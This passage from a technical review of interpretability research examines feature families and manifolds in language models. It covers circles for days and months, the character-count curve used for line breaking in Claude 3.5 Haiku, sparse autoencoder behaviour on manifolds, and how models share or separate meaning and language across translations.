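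This search found mostly noise. To find out why, the paper examined the model's own activations in early layers instead of latents, using pairs of words with a known relation, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern. Even these pairs were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids. In the first layer, the differences between paired words' activations varied mainly with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The activations also differed along other directions irrelevant to the relation, some of which had no obvious meaning.

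Li and colleagues removed the irrelevant directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which the differences vary a lot between relations but little within each relation. The differences then formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation.

However, the method is given each pair's relation, and with enough dimensions it can separate even arbitrary groups. A stronger test would fit the directions on some pairs and check them on others, or repeat the analysis with shuffled relations. Li and colleagues describe neither for the parallelograms. Their clear result also comes from activations, so it doesn't establish that the latents form parallelograms.

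The failed search is weak evidence against families as well. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so the search could easily miss a few hundred matching differences. A researcher testing "die" and "in" would not need such a search, because they would already know which four directions to compare.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues found clearer structure on a larger scale. They grouped latents that tend to fire in the same passages, and a classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction far better than from random directions. One group fired mainly on code and mathematics. Directions therefore carry information about broad categories, which are families only in the weakest sense.

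### When the members lie on a curve

Tokens and languages have no natural order, but angles, dates and counts do. In a family with an ordered parameter, neighbouring members should have similar directions, and the members may lie on a continuous curve. Researchers call such a curve (or surface, if there are two parameters) a feature manifold.

Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, explained how manifolds fit with the idea that features are directions. That idea combines two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features add together, and that lengthening a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Olah considered the claim about adding and scaling much more important, and a manifold can satisfy it. For example, a model could represent the day of the week as

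x = r (cos θ, sin θ),

where the angle θ gives the day and the length r gives the intensity. Fixing θ leaves a ray from the origin, which behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. The manifold is then like a family with infinitely many members, none of them special.

Olah suggested continuity as a test for whether a family is a manifold or a collection of separate features. If the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a manifold. The answer affects how researchers should count the family's members, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

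### Circles of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature statistically. A group of dimensions counts as a single feature only if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split because they are independent. A set of dog breeds with one direction each would split because a dog has only one breed, and so would a family of separate features for "die" in different languages. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both active.

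To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for resisting both kinds of split. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. The direction with the most variation usually represented intensity, so the full shape resembled a cone, which fits Olah's description.

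They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations. The circles therefore contain nearly all the information about the day that the model uses for this task. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

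Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few understandable examples. Such features could be rare, have more than two dimensions, or be hard to find by grouping similar directions.

They also tried something close to Olah's test. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" moved towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved towards Wednesday. This suggested a continuous circle, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

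The model represents the time of day mainly along another direction, nearly perpendicular to the ring. Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and checked which hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway round the ring to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the ring changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

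Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the ring in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation weakened and stayed close to the direction of one of them instead of moving to a point between them. By Olah's criterion, the days look more like a family of seven separate members arranged in a circle than a continuous manifold. The same may not be true of colour or temperature because, unlike them, days are already discrete. The names of the days explain part, but not all, of the step pattern.

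One of their experiments is close to the parallelogram test, with contexts in place of tokens and days in place of languages. They took passages from the web that end in the name of a day and made seven versions of each, one for every day. For a given day, the activations scattered between passages by 0.65 times the ring's radius. Subtracting each passage's average over its seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. In the notation above, this subtraction removes a(X), and the remaining scatter is c(X, Y).

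Squaring these numbers gives variances of about 0.42 and 0.05, so the passages' shared effect accounts for nearly seven eighths of the scatter. The days, which play the role of languages here, contribute a variance of about 1, the square of the ring's radius. The interaction, at 0.05, is about 5% of the days' variance and the interaction combined, while random directions would give nearly 100%. This rough calculation covers only the plane of the ring, which the researchers chose because it separates the days well, and the pattern might be less regular outside it. But it shows that the calculation is practical and that changing the day has almost the same effect in every context. However, "Tuesday" means the same thing in each passage, while the meaning of "die" changes between languages.

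### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most thorough study of an ordered family in a language model is about line breaks. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters so far in the line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input is a sequence of tokens and doesn't include their lengths.

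In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines are 50 characters wide. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would need ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicts a line break.

The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features and prose they had wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. They calculated each feature's average activation at each character count and found ten features in early layers whose activation rose and fell smoothly with the count. For instance, one fired from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two of the features were active. The ranges widened at higher counts, much as people's sense of number becomes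 less precise for larger quantities.

These ten features form a parameterised family because one template, a smooth bump that widens as it moves along the line, describes them all. The parameter is a measurable number, and the features cover its whole range. The family was easy to miss. Before testing on the wrapped text, the researchers had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they had not been able to tell how the features differed from reading the top examples.

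The smooth overlaps suggested that the features were samples from a curve. To see the curve, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

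Six dimensions are a compromise between 150, which would give each count its own perpendicular direction, and one, which would put all the counts on a straight line. On a line, the model would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without large activations. The bending also causes what the researchers call ringing, in which the similarity of two counts' vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again as the counts get further apart. In a simplified model, the researchers found that the best way to fit such a set of vectors into a few dimensions produces the same pattern.

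### How attention heads rotate the curve

The model represents the line width on a similar curve and stores it at each line-break token. To compare the count with the width, it uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the current token's activations by one matrix and an earlier token's activations by another. The dot product of the results determines how much attention the current token pays to the earlier one.

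Some heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. A simplified version with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose that the head turns count i into (cos ω(i + s), sin ω(i + s)) and width k into (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω sets how far each character moves the point around a circle. Their dot product is

cos ω(k − i − s),

which is largest when k = i + s. If s is 5, the head pays most attention to the previous line break when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. The real curves have more dimensions, which help to prevent false matches.

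The weights of the real heads fit this description. In the model's ordinary activations, the vectors for count i and width k are most similar when i equals k, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. One boundary head's matrices raise the peak similarity to almost 1 and shift it to a width slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

This is the closest result in language model research to the symmetric weights in InceptionV1. The difference between the count and the width matters more than their individual values, as with the angles of two curve detectors, so one rule replaces a separate weight for each pair.

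A single boundary head can't separate all the relevant distances. One head, for example, gives about the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of all the heads' outputs does separate these distances. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. Several heads also jointly produce the original count. Each head in the first layer contributes an almost straight line, and the sum of these contributions is curved.

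Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular spaces. When their vectors are added, a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers built these sums from separate averages for the two variables, so they assumed, without testing, that the variables don't interact. But the boundary also worked fairly well on real text, with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later features fire only when the next word is too long for the space left. As with the German neuron in Pythia 70M, a factored code seems to feed into a conjunctive one.

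### Changing the count

The researchers tested whether the model uses this curve by removing its dimensions from one early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. They also changed the count directly. If a is the activation at the end of the example and μ_c is the average activation for count c, they replaced a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

With a low enough count, the model should predict "aluminum" instead of a line break. Changing the count only within the six dimensions was enough to cause this switch. Similar experiments on the number of characters remaining also worked.

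The researchers also tested a prediction about new text. They noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the symbol "@@". In records of changes to computer code, this symbol can mark a place where counting should start again. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prose of the aluminum example drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they inserted had only a moderate effect. Those that disrupted the prediction substantially were mostly related to code or separators, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away. This is strong evidence for the account, because the researchers had not fitted it to such text.

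These experiments act on the whole curve rather than on individual features in the family. They show that the model uses the count and that the six dimensions carry it, but they don't show that the model treats each of the ten features as a unit.

### Two descriptions and the cost of the longer one

Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid. The model can be described as having ten features whose pattern of activity gives the count, or one curve on which position gives the count. Apart from reconstruction errors, either description can be derived from the other, because the two or three active features locate a point on the curve, and that point determines how active the features are.

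Describing a boundary head with features requires a person to understand more than describing it with curves. If there were ten features for the count and ten for the width, the feature description would take a table of 100 interactions, while the curve description takes one rotation and an offset. The list of features and interactions may be true, but it leaves out the rule that would shorten it. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding the longer description a "complexity tax".

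This is nearly the same as Olah's original argument for feature families, in which knowing the template saves people from studying each member. The curve also describes how members interact, but it was much harder to find. The researchers first tried to understand the task without features and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The features helped them identify the character count and the line width, and only then could they average the activations and draw the curves. They could do this because both quantities are known numbers, unlike people, emotions or most contexts in which "the" appears.

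### How many latents a curve needs

If a family samples a curve, the number of features in it could depend on the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a single circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, but the SAEs' training loss kept falling as they used more latents, and it could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

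The sparsity penalty explains why. If neighbouring latents are an angle φ apart, a point of length 1 halfway between them costs λ/cos(φ/2) to reconstruct exactly, and this is the most expensive point on the circle. More latents bring the cost closer to the minimum, λ:

| Latents around the circle | Angle between neighbours | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41λ |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08λ |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01λ |

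A dictionary could therefore use many latents for a common variable while missing rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single manifold took up most of the latents. Counting latents would greatly overestimate both the number of features and the size of that family.

But when the points also varied in intensity, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents for each dimension, or four for a circle. Evidence from real models is mixed. If an SAE packed many latents onto one curve, neighbouring latents should have almost identical directions. Such pairs were uncommon in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but more common in an SAE for the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors. Some of the latents in that SAE may be duplicates, however, and Michaud and colleagues left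 open whether the problem occurs in practice.

The features in the character-count family don't seem to divide the curve arbitrarily, because dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count has to begin, fixes the features' positions. Some features still split by a second variable. Three cover roughly the same range of counts, but one fires for all line widths, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line.

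Other dictionaries divide manifolds less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and compared three ways an SAE might represent a curve. A few latents could span all its dimensions, each latent could cover its own stretch, or many overlapping latents could jointly represent it. The SAEs mostly used many overlapping latents. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well after there were enough to span the curve.

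Their results for years show that the choice of parameter can also vary. Most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. This is closer to a factored code than to a series with one latent for each year.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways of working out which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, they took three latents each and checked whether five measures could recover the groups. Similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find their circles, did poorly. Measures based on when the latents fire did better. One of the best came from the Ising model in physics. If sᵢ is 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, the method fits

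p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, so Jᵢⱼ measures whether two latents fire together more or less than expected. A strongly negative value means that they avoid each other, as members of a family should if the parameter can take only one value at a time. Unlike O'Neill and colleagues' search for latents that fire together, which found no curved surfaces, this method can detect such pairs.

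Without using any labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. It will be harder to apply to rare features, because two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire on the same token only about once in 100 million tokens. A researcher would need several times that much text to tell whether latents for "die" in German and Dutch fire together less often than chance or are merely rare.

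## Whether language acts as a shared parameter: experiments on parallel text

Finding which rare latents activate together less often than chance would predict takes a lot of text. Parallel text, the same passage in several languages, offers a shortcut because researchers can change the language while keeping the meaning nearly fixed. Most of these experiments use translations, so the X in "X in language Y" is usually a meaning, such as smallness, rather than a token, such as "die".

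A model might have a separate feature for every pair of meaning and language (a conjunctive code), or features for meanings that combine with features for languages (a factored code). The formula from the parallelogram test covers both:

v(X, Y) = m + a(X) + b(Y) + c(X, Y).

In a purely factored code, the interaction c(X, Y) is zero. With an unrelated direction for every pair, it is large. The two codes predict different results when researchers change the language:

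| Experiment | Factored code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a passage | Most of the active features stay the same | Most of the active features change |
| Replace the features for one language with those for another | The model gives the same answer in the new language | No such features exist |
| Average a word's activations over several languages | The meaning survives | The average is a blend that the model can't use |

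A model could also switch codes from one layer to the next, so each result applies only to the layers that the researchers examined.

### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced each answer with an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on one prompt. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to approximate what the MLP layers compute instead of reconstructing activations.

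The three graphs were similar. Features for smallness and for opposites, which fire in many languages, led to features that promote words for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt. The two paths combined near the output, in features such as one for "big" in Chinese.

The researchers then changed each part of this process by itself:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages.
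- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the early features that mark the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

A factored code predicts all three results. But the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and the effect began only at about four times. The graphs also miss an important step that runs through attention. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The model evidently shares much of the computation between languages, though the computation is not identical in each.

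Some of the features that mark the language fire on an opening quotation mark in text of one language, which makes them "token X in language Y" features like the neurons for "die". Replacing the French features with the Chinese ones changes the output from French to Chinese, as expected if the features form a family with language as its parameter. This is among the best evidence for such a family in an ordinary language model, but it covers only one token and three languages. The researchers replaced these features together with others that mark the language at the beginning of a document, so the effect of the quotation-mark features alone is unknown.

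English is an exception to the pattern. The multilingual features for "large" connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese words, which depend more on "say X in language Y" features near the output. The English quotation-mark features promote the English word mainly by suppressing other features that would suppress it. In a fully regular family, the English features would have the same connections as their French counterparts. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the model's default output.

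To see whether other text follows the same pattern, the researchers used English paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, then compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared few features at the beginning and end of the model and more in the middle. They shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different scripts, as Chinese does from English and French.

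Translations mostly consist of different tokens, so they would activate different features even if each feature responded to its token regardless of language. The low overlap in early layers is therefore not evidence for token-in-language features.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in a later issue of *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap grows with the length of the text. Weak, meaningless activations could cause this by accumulating over a longer passage. To check, they compared single sentences from English and French paragraphs. The last sentences of matching paragraphs overlapped more than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less. This suggests that the model builds a more specific shared representation as it reads, so experiments on single words may underestimate how much it shares between languages.

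### A concept averaged over five languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested directly whether a model can change the language and the concept independently. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one run, Llama 2 7B had to translate a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and in the other, a word such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

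| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changes the language of the answer but not the concept. The model therefore determines the output language before it retrieves the concept. The result doesn't show how the model represents the concept. It could have one representation of "book" for all languages, or a German one with a separate route to each of the other languages.

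To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt. The model became more likely to give the right Chinese word than when the activations came from a single language, although the average should have been hard to use if each language had its own version of the concept. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement. Averaging across languages had the same benefit in several other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

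One weakness is that Chinese was among the five languages, so the average already contained the word the model had to produce. A further experiment avoided this problem by having the model write English definitions from averages that included no English. These definitions were about as good as the ones it wrote when prompted directly.

In the formula, b(Y) and c(X, Y) each average to zero over a complete set of languages, so the average for a concept is m + a(X). The experiment shows that this shared part is enough for translating and defining words. But averaging removes the interaction c(X, Y) however large it is, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model also has a specific feature for each concept in each language. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that languages and concepts may be entangled in subtler ways.

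The experiments also used only simple concepts such as "lemon", for which separate features are less necessary than for a token like "die".

### Shared features for grammar

Grammar is a harder case, because languages differ in which distinctions they make. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and a linear probe for each combination of concept and language. They then estimated which 32 latents most influenced each probe.

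Different languages shared up to half of these latents for the same concept. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama 3, removing every latent that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the quarter of those latents shared by the most languages lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

These figures describe what the probes use, which may differ from what the model uses. The researchers therefore picked one latent for each concept and changed its activation while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For many concepts, this was often enough to change the translation, for example from present to past tense, and it rarely changed the other grammatical concepts they measured. For other concepts, changing one latent was often not enough. The interventions usually needed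 activations outside the normal range, and some produced nonsense. Some latents that strongly influenced a probe seemed to have little effect on the model's output.

The dictionaries may make features look more shared across languages than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, which contains few Turkish or Hebrew plurals. A feature specific to one of those languages might be too rare to get its own latent, like the London boroughs that lacked latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

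*The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese to test whether models use one circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process and different circuits where they don't. It reports evidence that models reuse the same circuit for shared processes, as we would expect if models create language-specific features mainly where languages differ.

The amount of sharing also varies widely between models. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve the same mathematics problems in six languages. They trained SAEs with 128 latents active at a time on the models' reasoning, and measured how many latents were active in both languages of a pair.

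| Model | Share of active latents common to two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% |

The figure for Llama looks very different from Brinkmann and colleagues' result for a larger Llama model, but the two studies measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues counted only the latents most relevant to a grammatical concept across a whole sentence. Bogdanov and Huang counted every latent active at one point in the reasoning, where the words may not correspond across languages. They also trained their Llama SAEs on far less data than their Qwen3 4B ones, because Llama solved only 60 of the problems in all six languages. Gemma's high figure could include latents that fire on almost any text, because the measure doesn't subtract the overlap between unrelated problems.

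Bogdanov and Huang then tested whether the shared latents have the same effect in each language. They replaced the latents' values in one language with those from another and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. They also trained a second kind of SAE to produce similar latents for the same problem in every language. This made latent activity more similar across languages at nearly every layer tested. In Gemma, however, swapping the values of the new SAE's shared latents disrupted the output more per latent than swapping those of the first SAE, at all 16 layers. Similar patterns of activity are therefore weak evidence that features are interchangeable.

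### Latents for whole languages

A factored code also needs features for the languages themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 latents, each specific to one of 15 languages, among about two million covering every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the 540 were in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

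Suppressing the latents for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them could shift the model's output into that language. Counting the active latents for each language identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

The 540 latents represent whole languages. To qualify, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A latent for "die" in German would fail because no single word is that common. Even "the" makes up only about one in 20 words of English. The search therefore excluded "token X in language Y" latents, so we can't estimate how many of them exist from the count of 540.

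In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ranked latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by a simpler score. The score is a latent's average activation in one language minus its average in nine others, measured on translations of the same sentences. It also favours latents that fire across much of a language over those that fire strongly on a few tokens. A latent that fires with strength 10 on 2% of German tokens averages 0.2, while one that fires with strength 2 on 60% of them averages 1.2.

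In most languages, one latent scored far above the rest. To find out whether such latents respond to words or to their context, the researchers wrote Spanish sentences that ended in a French or Korean noun. The Spanish latent was more active on the foreign noun than when the noun stood alone, and the latent for the noun's own language was less active. Both effects were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones and in deeper layers. The latents therefore combine information from the word and its context, and unlike a feature for one token, they do so for any noun the researchers tried.

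Removing the top two latents for a language increased the model's loss on that language far more than on other languages. In some layers, removing both French latents together increased the loss on French text by much more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. This may be because each latent can partly make up for the loss of the other, as in the group of six neurons that promotes words starting with a vowel. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so even for the language parameter, features don't match values one to one.

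Other studies also found that models can use language features to control their output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a representation shared by all the languages it studied, followed by language-specific features in later layers. It also changed the output language by intervening on a small set of features. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) strengthened three latents in Gemma 3 12B for the language of a question. This raised average accuracy across nine languages from 54.5% to 65.8% on a multiple-choice test of cause and effect. In their validation tests, intervening in layer 6 worked about as well as intervening in the last of the model's 48 layers.

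None of these studies searches for single cells. To do that, one could choose a token such as "die", drop the requirement that a latent fire often, and compare the latents active on that token in German and Dutch sentences.

### Shifts between languages

If language is a parameter, the same operation should turn a model's representation of any English passage into its representation of the German translation. The simplest such operation is adding a constant vector. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) measured how much of the difference between representations of translations lies in a few shared directions. They used mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

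For problem X in languages Y and Y′, the difference is

v(X, Y′) − v(X, Y) = [b(Y′) − b(Y)] + [c(X, Y′) − c(X, Y)].

The averages for eleven languages can differ in at most ten dimensions. In a purely factored code, those ten dimensions would contain the whole difference between versions of the same problem in different languages. The researchers fitted the dimensions on one collection of problems and tested them on another. The dimensions captured the least slightly past the middle of each model, between 24% and 45% of the difference's squared length, depending on the model. Ten dimensions fitted to the differences within individual problems captured only slightly more, 30% to 46%.

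So in the middle layers, a shift common to all problems accounts for less than half of the difference. Some of the remainder may come from wording and from how each language divides into tokens, and the rest could be interaction between language and meaning. It is also unclear how much of the common shift is specific to language, because in two of the four models, the ten directions in which activations vary most, found without language labels, captured slightly more of the difference than the language averages did.

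This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high overlap that Lindsey and colleagues found in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The percentages describe how the difference between translations is distributed, so the difference could still be small in those layers.

Removing the fitted directions did not remove the information about language, since a new classifier trained on what was left still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. In Qwen2.5 7B, one edit to these directions raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. Keeping the question in its own language but giving the worked examples in English raised accuracy by a similar amount and lowered that share much further. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that an edit has separated language from reasoning.

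### Rotations between languages

A family can be regular without a constant shift. Suppose two meanings have the directions (2, 0) and (0, 2) in English, and their German directions are the same ones rotated by 90 degrees, (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The steps from English to German are then (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), which are perpendicular, so the parallelogram test fails. But anyone who knows the rotation can predict every German direction from its English counterpart. In the formula, c(X, Y) is large but follows a rule. This is equivariance, with translation from English to German as the transformation.

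Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tested a rule of this kind. They asked eight models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, whether 1,500 claims were true, giving each claim in eight languages. The models generally did best in English. For each other language, the researchers fitted the transformation

h′ = R(h − μ_Y) + μ_English,

where h is the activation at the token on which the model gives its verdict, μ_Y is the average for the language, and R is a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection). They applied it at up to three layers and let the model continue as usual. They fitted it on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. The table gives the average AUC in languages other than English.

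| Transformation | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation, fitted on matching claims | 0.853 |
| Any linear map, fitted on matching claims | 0.786 |
| Random rotation of the same size | 0.658 |
| Shift and rotation, fitted on mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The gain was largest for Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The control with mismatched claims is the most informative for feature families because it keeps the overall distribution of activations in each language and removes only the information about which claims correspond. This control made the models much worse, so the successful rotation must depend on how particular claims match up.

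The rotation alone achieved 74% of the full gain, and the shift alone achieved 43%. In an earlier version of the study, Ahmad and colleagues tried a single direction for each language, but it failed the mismatched control in four of six models. Both results suggest that a constant offset is too simple a description of language, at least in the transformed layers.

Like the prediction of a sixth emotion vector from five, this study tests a rule on new cases, but it covers only a small part of the representation. The model's answer depends on whether a claim is true, so the result could come from a regular relation between the directions for truth in different languages. The result doesn't establish that the directions for "lemon" or "die" follow the same rotation, or prove that the relation is a rotation at all. An unrestricted linear map did worse, probably because it has too many free values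 to fit reliably from 750 pairs of claims.

### Translation heads and a translation latent

Researchers have also found a division between meaning and language in attention heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models five example translations followed by a sentence to translate, and damaged the examples in two ways. In one, they put the translations into a mixture of languages to remove the information about the target language. In the other, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the target language to remove the link in meaning. They then set one head at a time to its average output on undamaged prompts and measured how much this helped the model.

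Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect, and these were largely the same for all 20 combinations of English with ten other languages. The top 5% of heads for target language were mostly different from the top 5% for meaning. Heads in both groups made up 13% of all the heads in either, so about 23% of each group was also in the other, compared with 5% for random groups of the same size.

Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group (language heads and meaning heads) made Gemma 3 12B translate without any instruction about as well as it did with one. Models could no longer write in the right language after the language heads were removed. The outputs of the meaning heads worked across language pairs with little loss.

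This is good evidence that models separate the choice of output language from preserving meaning. But the heads' outputs are averaged over many different sentences, so they represent the task and not the content of any one sentence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the words in a sentence have shared or language-specific features.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, found a similar separation in how well models translate. They predicted the quality score for each pair of languages by adding one number for the source language and one for the target language. These sums explained 93% of the variation in scores for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for Aya 23 8B, so little of the variation was specific to particular pairs. This would be expected if models translate through a shared representation, but also if some languages were easier for the model to read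 or write than others, however it stores their words.

Much of the evidence for shared features comes from finding the same latent active in several languages. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed that a recurring latent may have little effect. They looked for latents that are active when a model is about to translate, in four settings with different source, target and instruction languages. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 latents passed their tests in all four settings, and a separate search in Gemma 3 4B also happened to find 22.

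The researchers doubled each latent's activation or set it to zero, then scored the resulting translations. In each model, only one latent consistently improved translation when doubled and damaged it when set to zero. Most of the others had small effects or effects that changed direction between settings. The consistent latent in Gemma 2 worked in all 23 settings, including some with no English, and the one in Gemma 3 worked in 22.

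Shared features exist, but counts of shared activity probably overestimate how many matter for a given task. Other latents might matter for tasks the researchers did not test, or could replace one another. In studies such as Bogdanov and Huang's, the interventions on latents are more convincing than the counts.

### Which layers use which code

The experiments on shared meaning are largely compatible with the separate "die" neurons for German, Dutch and Afrikaans if models use different codes at different depths. In early layers, a model has to determine what a token means, which depends on the language. A feature for "die" in German can indicate that the word is an article. Middle layers can then use meanings that many languages share, while separate features represent the language. Near the output, the model has to turn a meaning back into the right word for the language.

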